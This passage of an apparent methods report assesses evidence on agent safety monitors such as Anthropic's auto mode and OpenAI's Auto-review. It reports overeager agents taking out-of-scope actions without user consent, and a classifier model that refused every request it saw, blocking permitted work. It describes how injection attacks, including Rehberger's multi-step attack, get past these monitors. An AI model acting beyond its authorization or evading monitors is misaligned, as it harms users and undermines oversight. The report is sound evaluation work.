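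Codex shows the same gap between a company's figures and AmPermBench's results. OpenAI's reviewer, called Auto-review, caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in tests by Trębacz and colleagues, but missed 93% of out-of-scope actions in AmPermBench. The difference is partly due to the setup, since Auto-review normally handles only actions that leave the sandbox, while in this study it also reviewed commands inside the sandbox and ran on a different model. It is also partly due to how Auto-review weighs risk. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Better information about permission can't prevent this kind of miss, because Auto-review had already rated the authorization as low.

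### Auto mode compared with people

The testers in Anthropic's August study worked on coding tasks in an environment built for it. Auto mode blocked 800 of the planted commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed another 110. The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

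This is good evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive approval. But the testers had none of their own work at stake, and developers may be more careful with their own projects, though it's unclear how much more. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those are presumably harmless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how often they approve various actions without close review. Those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not generally more careful about approving its actions. These are self-reports, so they don't provide a detection rate to compare with the 13.6%.

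The 89% also doesn't show an improvement over the 83% detection rate for overeager actions in March, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while whether a real action was overeager often depended on whether the user had consented to it. The August study didn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same sessions.

The comparison of real sessions is the only test of auto mode that measures harm in ordinary work. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had an LLM rate how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm from actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

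These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which matters if one mode's sessions are flagged more often than the other's. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. If all serious harm occurred in flagged sessions, it would affect 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

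Users also chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake could do serious damage, which would make manual sessions look more harmful. But auto mode lets the agent work uninterrupted for longer, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session and could hide some of auto mode's benefit. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may not be typical. Anthropic also reports no check of the LLM's ratings against human judgments. If the LLM interpreted authorization as the classifier did, it might have missed some of the harm that the classifier allowed.

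"Manual approval" also doesn't mean that a person approved every command. As of June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run essentially any code without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, so some of its advantage may come from reviewing commands that would have run without a prompt in manual mode. The comparison is fair for a company choosing a default setting, because it reflects how people use manual mode. It is much weaker evidence about a team that has no such rules and reads every prompt.

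Anthropic claims in its August post that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested." Only the study with testers and the comparison of sessions include results for manual review. The tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs compare auto mode with an earlier version, with Codex, or with no safeguards, so they can't support that claim.

OpenAI's main figure for convenience has a related problem. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI thus treats the user's approval as a sign that the action was acceptable. If Codex users are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous actions that Auto-review was right to refuse.

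### Attacks by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set, where it caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is decent evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

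The headline fall from 12% to 7% is less informative, because it combines the held-out attacks with those Anthropic had already seen. The post also doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions. Like any test on recorded sessions, this one doesn't show what an attacker or a misbehaving agent would do after a refusal.

Trajectory Labs tested its attacks on live agents. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but almost none succeeded without it either. The average success rate for unprotected models was 0.09%, which is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models.

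The same evaluation is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Switching to Auto-review also turns on the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of the reduction. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, so the tests did not include the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

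The 5.83% is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic injections. OpenAI measured the share of bad requests that the reviewer refused, while Trajectory Labs measured the share of attacks that succeeded against the whole product. The choice of attacks also affects the results. OpenAI's detection rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although its researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

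Rehberger designed an attack specifically for auto mode. Claude Code, running Opus 5, was asked to summarize a web page and ended up running the attacker's code. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the attack succeeded three, three and four times in three sets of five runs. Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they show that auto mode can fail in this way.

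Rehberger's attack succeeded in ten of 15 runs and the Trajectory Labs attacks in none of 720, but the latter were static injections optimized against an older model, while Rehberger adapted the attack to auto mode. Rehberger's attack also belongs to a different class, in which the attacker arranges the agent's working environment so that a series of steps that each look harmless ends in running hostile code. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the agent never follows instructions from the page. A detector that looks for planted instructions would therefore find none.

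The two results conflict only if the 0% means that auto mode resists attackers in general, which Anthropic doesn't claim. According to Rehberger, the company replied that auto mode exists for convenience and that its classifier doesn't guarantee security. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which limits the damage even when the classifier is wrong.

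In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. In a false positive rate, this block counts the same as one that only delays a routine command.

### What each test actually tested

Anthropic updates auto mode often, so a result may not describe later versions. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and its default later changed to Sonnet 5. Version 2.1.195 added a rule against commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond what the user named, such as one that also affects other people's jobs. This example closely resembles one of the AmPermBench tasks, and Ji and colleagues tested auto mode before the rule existed. Trajectory Labs used version 2.1.205, and Yang and colleagues used 2.1.311.

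Testers sometimes change the mechanism they are testing. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) included auto mode in a comparison of approval systems but ran the classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results are evidence about Anthropic's rules and prompt with a different model, not about the product people use.

Replacing the model can also produce a misleading improvement. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's classifier on the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134. From the miss rate alone, readers would have concluded that the stronger model had better judgment.

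The position of an instruction can determine the result of a test. To test how auto mode judges particular tool calls, *Ajar* (2026) told the agent to make them. Auto mode allowed some calls and refused others when the instruction was in the system prompt, which the developer normally writes, but allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's message. Anthropic designed the classifier to accept most actions that the user specifically requests, so a benchmark that presents its dangerous actions as user requests could produce a miss rate near 100% without measuring how auto mode handles an overeager agent.

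## Sample sizes, rare harms and the reliability of labels

The auto mode results come from samples ranging in size from 10,000 tool calls to five runs of one attack. A percentage from a small sample can be far from the true rate. A large sample is little better if its cases are nearly identical or its labels are wrong.

### Confidence intervals

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. Another 52 actions collected in the same way would probably give a different number of misses. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

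| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls that auto mode blocked | About 40 of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Synthetic data leaks that it missed | About 57 of 1,000 | 4% to 7% |
| Real overeager actions that it missed | About 9 of 52 | 9% to 30% |
| Successes of Rehberger's main attack | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |

The true miss rate for overeager actions could therefore be anywhere from about half the published figure to nearly double it. This range is valid only if the 52 actions resemble a random sample, and no formula can correct for the fact that they include only mistakes somebody noticed.

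One success is enough to prove that an attack exists, but Rehberger's three in five barely narrow down how often it works.

Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language model tests, which often have thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated smaller tests with known true rates. With 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian interval, both easy to calculate with standard software.

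Intervals also help readers interpret a comparison that finds no clear difference. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), attacks succeeded in 20 of 144 attempts without a guardrail and 18 of 144 with it. If the attempts are independent, the guardrail could have lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points or raised it by about 6. The test therefore can't show that the guardrail is useless, but it suggests that the guardrail is weaker than assumed in the study's earlier simulation.

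### What zero successes allow

The simple formula fails when a test records no successes, because the observed rate is zero and the interval has zero width. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that wouldn't make a run of failures surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication.

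Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks against each Claude model in auto mode, and none succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4%, on the success rate. But the attacks were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If all ten repeats of a scenario succeed or fail together, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of independent results is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.2, the 720 attempts count as about 257 independent results, and the limit is 1.2%. The correlation can't be estimated from these results because every repeat failed.

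Other experiments can give a rough idea of how alike repeated attempts are. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found them close to independent, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 means complete independence. Dividing 720 by 1.24 would raise the limit only to about 0.5%. However, the study tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one type of task, and the best family of attacks succeeded about half the time. A stronger model might resist nearly every scenario but fail consistently on a few, so its repeats could be much more alike.

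Neither limit covers attacks unlike the 72 scenarios, such as Rehberger's.

Papers with perfect scores often claim more than this arithmetic allows. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports "complete mitigation" across 400 evaluations and 55 attack types. Even if all 400 runs had the defense switched on and were independent, the true attack success rate could be as high as 0.75%. Treating each attack type as a single result raises that upper limit to about 5%. Some attack types also failed without any defense, so blocking them is not evidence that the defense works.

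*DefenseComposer* (2026) handles the same problem better by warning that zero successes in 40 runs are compatible with a rate of up to 8.8%. The rule of three gives 7.5%, which is slightly lower because it calculates only an upper limit, while the paper uses the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval.

Researchers can also use the rule to plan a test. To show that a mechanism misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, they need about 300 independent dangerous actions with no misses. A mechanism that caught all of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions could still have a miss rate of nearly 6%.

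### Runs, scenarios and the unit of analysis

Repeats of one scenario are an example of clustering, in which results within a group tend to be alike. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large as when every question was treated as independent. The questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the adjustment changed the standard error by only 10%, so researchers have to calculate it for each dataset. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

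Running each scenario more often reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. In an example by Miller, in which difficulty varies evenly between questions, repeats can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds. Asking each question ten times would cut it by 60%, while using ten times as many questions would cut it by 90%.

Ji and colleagues used a clustered bootstrap for AmPermBench. The method works as follows:

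1. Draw 128 prompts at random from the original 128, allowing the same prompt to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the actions from each drawn prompt together, and calculate the miss rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This gave an interval of 73.8% to 87.4% around the miss rate of 81.0%. Treating all 142 unsafe actions as independent gives almost the same interval (74% to 87%), so clustering within prompts made little difference. Clustering within the four kinds of work probably matters more, since their miss rates ranged from 53% for canceling jobs to 93% for deleting stored files. The published interval applies to similar prompts for the same four kinds of work, but the miss rate for a fifth kind could fall well outside it.

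Ji and colleagues also wrongly state that two of their intervals do not overlap. The reported miss rate fell from 94.4% (interval 83.3% to 100%) for requests naming one target to 77.6% (65.6% to 88.9%) for the broadest requests. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and an interval for the difference itself would be a better test. The paper does describe the trend as exploratory and partly due to the mix of tasks.

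To do any of these calculations, a reader needs to know the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one case. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, report that a restrictive sandbox reduced benign utility to 6 of 8, and they make clear that they are counting runs, not independent samples. The eight runs were four tasks run twice each, and both failures came from the one task that required an upload, so the evidence about utility is one failed task in four.

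The choice of unit can also change the reported failure rate. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counted a case as broken if at least one attack succeeded. When the defense was to repeat the user's request after each tool result, attacks broke an average of 34 of the 90 cases per model, or 37%. If a case counts as broken when any of the five models fails, the total is 62 cases, or 69%. Both figures are correct, but a company that uses one model needs the 37% figure.

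Papers don't always adjust for clustering. *Overeager Coding Agents* treats its runs as independent, although it discloses this and uses a paired test to compare the same scenarios with and without a statement of consent. Most language model evaluations still have no error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for calculating clustered intervals.

### When dangerous actions are rare

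A monitor that does well on a balanced test may produce mostly false alarms in use. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging what an alarm means from the detector's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the event is.

Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. These are auto mode's rates from March, but the frequency of dangerous actions is invented. In a million actions, the monitor would give these results:

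| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Only 83 of the 4,083 alarms are correct, or about 2%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of actions that are dangerous (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 17% of the alarms would be correct, and if one in 100 were, 68% would be.

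Better detection would hardly make the alarms more reliable. A monitor that caught all 100 dangerous actions would still be right in only 2.4% of its alarms. With detection unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008% for half the alarms to be correct. Axelsson likewise concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. In the paper's main example, 20 of a million daily log records came from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records.

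How much this matters depends on who handles the alarms. In the table, a human reviewer would see 48 false alarms for every real one. Axelsson cites studies of industrial plant operators suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm once half its warnings are false, though no one had tested this in computer security. In auto mode, the agent handles the refusals, so the same 2% is much less of a problem.

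False alarms also accumulate over a session. With a 0.4% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one needless block in 200 reviewed actions is about 55%. But needless blocks tend to cluster. In AmPermBench's service-restart tasks, for example, the agent retried blocked commands, and each retry counted as another error. Clustering leaves the average number of needless blocks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer sessions.

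The same calculation weakens one of Anthropic's examples. Auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work." If each session had about 26 reviewed actions, a 0.4% false positive rate would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions even if none of the actions were dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many of Gusto's refusals were justified.

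Rare harms require large trials. If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 and a mechanism halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test.

### How labels fail

These calculations assume that the action labels are correct. In AmPermBench, an LLM judge labeled the actions, and a person independently checked 50 of them. The two agreed on 44, or 88%, but with only 50 checks the interval runs from 76% to 94%. They could therefore disagree on about 14 to 60 of all 253 actions.

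To test how much the six disagreements mattered, Ji and colleagues reversed those labels, which lowered the miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%. This test covers only the labels the person checked. A harsher test is to assume that 12% of all the labels are wrong and that every error exaggerated the miss rate. Removing 30 misses would lower the rate to 76%, so auto mode would still have missed most unsafe actions on this benchmark.

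They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 88% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.82 implies chance agreement of about 33%. Chance agreement would be about 50% or more if the only labels were safe and unsafe, so the comparison probably used the paper's four categories, which combine an action's safety with whether auto mode blocked it. The log already shows which actions auto mode blocked, so agreeing on that takes no judgment. Agreement of 88% on safety alone would give a kappa of at most about 0.76.

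Agreement between the person and the LLM judge also doesn't establish that the labels are fair. Both used the same answer key, so the check shows whether the judge applied the key correctly, but not whether a vague request authorized an action, which was the main dispute about this benchmark. Ambiguous authorization also affects Anthropic's test of 52 actions, where each disputed label could change the miss rate by about two percentage points.

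The choice of judge can matter far more than sampling error. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 runs. The methods gave similar rates of complete attack success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%. The share of runs in which the attack had any effect was thus 7.6% by one method and 12.6% by the other. With so many runs, sampling error is less than half a point. Papers that count partial successes need to define them precisely and have people check a sample of the labels.

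Labels from ordinary code can be wrong too. Singh and Srinivasa planted a fake secret in each run and used a fixed program to check whether it had left the system. The program missed three disclosures in which the agent had encoded the secret. The researchers found them because they had saved what was sent. In another of their experiments, the judge inside the guardrail failed in 12 of 80 runs, which they left unscored. Leaving out such runs avoids bias only if the failures are unrelated to the outcome.

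A label of "safe" may also mean only that the agent never encountered the danger. *AgentS4D* (2026) separates safe runs with evidence that the agent read the attack from those without such evidence, and doesn't count the latter as successful defenses. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly marks a safety check as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step. Without these distinctions, a mechanism that makes an agent give up early would look protective.

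People who know which condition they are judging may favor the result they expect. Zhang and Jiang's review of their own guardrail's alarms had this weakness. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents and written rules, the person classifying the agents' final messages didn't know which rules each agent had received. One message revealed the condition by naming the rules file, and the study notes this. Hiding the condition takes little effort when reviewers read only text, and it works just as well for judging blocked and allowed actions.

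Label errors distort results more when harms are rare. Suppose an LLM judge labels the million actions in the earlier example. It recognizes all 100 dangerous actions but also labels 1% of the harmless ones as dangerous. It then labels about 10,100 actions as dangerous, and nearly all of them are harmless. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the monitor blocks only about 123 of these actions, and its measured miss rate is 99% instead of 17%. A judge that is right 99% of the time therefore can't be used to measure misses in ordinary traffic unless people check the actions it labels as dangerous.

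## Which kinds of evidence predict protection in use

A company choosing a guardrail wants to know whether a better test score means less harm once the guardrail is installed. Researchers could find out by comparing many mechanisms to see whether the ones that score better on a given test also prevent more harm in use. If they do, the test has predictive validity. No published study has measured the predictive validity of tests for runtime safety mechanisms.

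### The missing study

Researchers would need to put perhaps 20 mechanisms through the same trace test, public benchmark and fixed-budget adaptive attack. They would then assign the mechanisms at random to comparable teams using the same agent, and count harmful incidents over several months. For each test, they would calculate the rank correlation between its results and the field results, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the mechanisms.

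The people counting incidents would need to judge harm independently of the tests. If one LLM judge labeled both the test cases and the field incidents, a guardrail that shared the judge's mistakes would look good on both. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of depression assessment. Models predicted a diagnostic score better from the interview that determined the score than from a life-history interview, but this advantage didn't carry over to a separate self-report measure.

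The study would also need nearly a million sessions to test 20 mechanisms, based on the earlier estimate of about 47,000 sessions per group to detect that a mechanism halves a rare harm. Even 20 mechanisms is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared about 20 models and estimated that they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

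Benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often had no feedback on how people used their safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and concluded that nobody had validated the results against real incident data. Only five of the 40 ran agents in containers or on live systems.

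### How well tests agree with one another

Two tests that rank mechanisms very differently can't both be excellent predictors of the same harm. Most studies of agreement between tests rank models rather than mechanisms, and they find little agreement. Wang and colleagues ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmark scores. Two tests with a correlation that low can't both correlate above 0.78 with harm in use, though one of them could still predict it very well.

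The three benchmarks measure different behaviors, so they can disagree without any of them being faulty. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but when it judged recorded traces, it recognized only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between these two abilities with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

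Li and colleagues report even less agreement among four benchmarks, but their AgentDojo column looks wrong. It lists a 100% attack success rate for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all had a rate of 0% on InjecAgent, the other injection benchmark. A reversed scale would explain this. Correcting it would change the study's strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and a test of misaligned behavior, from −0.53 to +0.53.

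There is less evidence about guardrails. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guardrail models on content from eight domains. Models that did well on one kind of social media content tended to do well on other kinds, but different models led in different domains. *SoK* (2025) compared jailbreak guardrails and found that none was best on all five measures, which included attack success, false positives and delay.

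Two of the adaptive-attack studies described earlier, Nasr et al. and MetaPI, report enough figures to calculate rank correlations between defenses.

| Attack success rates compared | Defenses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack and adaptive search, both on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive search on Gemini 2.5 Pro and on GPT-5 Mini | 7 | −0.14 |
| Adaptive attacks in AppWorld and in VitaBench, same DeepSeek agent | 6 | 0.78 |

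On Gemini, the fixed attack predicted fairly well which defenses would do best against the search, but it greatly underestimated how often each would fail. The ranking on Gemini did not predict the ranking on GPT-5 Mini. With so few defenses, none of the three correlations is statistically significant, but they suggest that testers should use the agent that the guardrail will protect, even if they have to simplify the tasks.

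### Predictions checked against use

OpenAI has done something close to the missing study, but for models rather than guardrails. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. They use the rate of undesirable replies as a prediction and compare it with the rate after release.

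OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcome. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. According to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15. The largest errors were about tenfold.

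A developer could test a guardrail the same way, by replaying real sessions to predict its error rates and checking those predictions after installation. Outsiders might be able to do this too, since OpenAI found that conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, also gave surprisingly accurate predictions of its models' failure rates. Replaying agent sessions is harder because the tester has to simulate the results of tool calls.

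Uber's Persona Guardrail was tested on a benchmark and in production, and it produced fewer false positives and false negatives in production. Pal and colleagues report that it wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless interactions on the benchmark and under 1% in production. But the two settings involved different agents and labeling methods, and results from one mechanism can't show whether mechanisms with better benchmark scores protect better in use.

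### The same guards in a simulator and a database

The nearest direct evidence comes from *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same kind of guard in two settings. It studied accidents in which the facts change after an agent has read them. For example, an agent might read that a data snapshot has passed validation and decide to promote it for others to use. Before the agent acts, another program may record that validation has now failed, which makes the promotion unsafe, or add an audit note, which does not affect its safety. Either change gives the record a new version number.

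The study compared three main guards. An epoch guard blocks an action if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it if the relevant record has changed. A predicate guard rechecks the conditions for the action, such as "validation passed," and blocks it only if one no longer holds.

Three small open models proposed actions for 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. Zheng and colleagues replayed the 3,456 proposals through each guard, first in a simulator and then on a PostgreSQL database. During the database runs, a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. A separate checker used the database's log and final state to decide whether each saved change was unsafe. The rates below are shares of all proposals.

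| Guard | Unsafe, simulator | Unsafe, database | Needless blocks, simulator | Needless blocks, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Epoch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Version, number recorded by the software | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Predicate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Version, number supplied by the agent | Not tested | 4.9% | Not tested | 33.4% |
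| Predicate, permission checked in a separate system | Not tested | 8.0% | Not tested | 0.0% |

Every guard tested in both the simulator and the database had the same scores in each. This is limited evidence for the simulator, because the guards follow fixed rules and the database trials reused the simulator's proposals and changes. The database trials were more useful for exposing details the simulator had left out. One was where the version number came from. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a version number other than the one it had been shown. If another program's change happened to raise the record to that number, the guard let the action through, and 14.7% of the model's proposals ended in an unsafe change. Another was the delay between checking permission in a separate system and changing the data, during which someone could revoke the permission.

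The timing of changes made an even larger difference. One baseline checked the conditions and then wrote its change in a separate step. When Zheng and colleagues forced another change between the two steps, 45.5% of the baseline's actions were unsafe. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% were. The version guard's needless blocks also depended on the workload. In one set of trials, they rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

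The study also included five hazards that the predicate guard's conditions didn't cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The predicate guard, which did best on the main test, let all five through, while the epoch guard and the version guard with the recorded number each blocked three. A company that chose the predicate guard for its main test score would be relying on the guard's list of conditions being complete.

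The database ran locally, scripts made the changes, and the same researchers developed the guards and the checker for the same tasks. The study compares one artificial setting with a more realistic one and has no field evidence, so it can't establish that either setting predicts harm in a company's real infrastructure.

### The record in network security

Researchers who build software to detect network break-ins have faced this problem for much longer. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested detectors funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency, on artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory never showed this traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry many odd but harmless packets that a detector might flag, and McHugh found no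 sign that the laboratory had considered them.

Traffic also seemed too low. It averaged about 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh examined, compared with about 500 in a single university building with about 100 workstations. The test had 64 probes (attempts to find weak points) and 114 attacks in which an ordinary user tried to gain full control of a machine, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. An overall detection rate was therefore unlikely to match performance in the field. Most attacks also targeted a handful of machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by watching only those.

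McHugh argued that the laboratory had to show that its artificial setting hadn't affected the results, but he did not show that the test had ranked the detectors wrongly. By contrast, *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann of the same laboratory, describes both the traffic and the attacks as realistic.

In 2010, Sommer and Paxson asked why operators of real networks rarely used machine learning to detect unusual activity, even though it had succeeded commercially in other fields. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) recounts their argument that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has already seen, while defenders also need to find new attacks. *On Bridging the Semantic Gap between Machine Learning and Information Security* (2020) lists their other reasons, including the serious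 consequences of errors, the enormous variety of normal traffic and the difficulty of sound evaluation. It also cites work on malware detectors that missed far more malware in deployment than in testing, partly because the proportion of malware was different.

Much of this applies to agents. Many traces are synthetic, dangerous actions are far more common in tests than in ordinary work, and authors can tune a guardrail to the test. Guardrails also become less accurate on new prompts, which resembles the problem with unfamiliar attacks.

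The history of intrusion detection is a good reason to distrust scores from artificial data, but it is a poor basis for predicting that guardrails will fail in use, because guardrails have some advantages over network detectors. A guardrail can often read the user's request and compare an action with it, while a network detector has to infer intent from traffic. An LLM guardrail doesn't have to learn what is normal from one network's records, and a false alarm may only require a retry. Companies have also deployed guardrails widely, so their logs may already contain the data needed to study whether test scores predict protection in use.

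### Attackers who adapt and attackers who don't

When the threat is a hostile attacker, a mechanism's failure under adaptive attack is more informative than its success on a fixed test. A real attacker can keep looking for an attack that works, as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 defenses they tested.

Attackers may not need to adapt if they can try repeatedly. In a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a detector combined with marked tool results cut the success rate of a single attempt from 62.8% to 6.6%, but attackers allowed up to 25 attempts always succeeded. The simulation assumes that guardrails weaken with each attempt. Without that assumption, 25 independent attempts at the 6.6% rate would still succeed at least once 82% of the time.

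The strongest counterargument is that most attackers may never adapt. Planting a copied injection on many web pages takes little effort, and McHugh's point about probes suggests that most attacks may be of this low-effort kind. Suppose Guardrail A stops 99% of fixed attacks and 10% of adaptive ones, while Guardrail B stops 80% and 50%. Guardrail A then lets fewer attacks through if less than about 32% of them are adaptive. A buyer who looked only at the adaptive results would choose Guardrail B, which would be the wrong choice below that share. None of the studies described so far measured what share of real attacks on agents is adaptive.

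The number of attacks is a poor measure of damage. An attacker who spends a week on one agent probably chose it because it controls something valuable. Others can also copy a successful attack, which then becomes a fixed attack that existing tests don't include. Results from adaptive attacks should therefore carry more weight for a public agent that handles money or private data. For an internal agent with little worth stealing, success rates against a large and recent collection of fixed attacks may better predict protection.

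### Accidents in ordinary work

For accidents, real traffic is usually more informative than adversarial tests, because the accident rate depends on what people ask for and how the agent normally behaves. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. Adversarial tests can also exaggerate how often accidents happen. In the database study, forcing changes to occur at the worst moment made one check look more than 200 times as dangerous as it did with random timing. Auto mode likewise missed far more actions on deliberately ambiguous requests than in a sample from employees' sessions.

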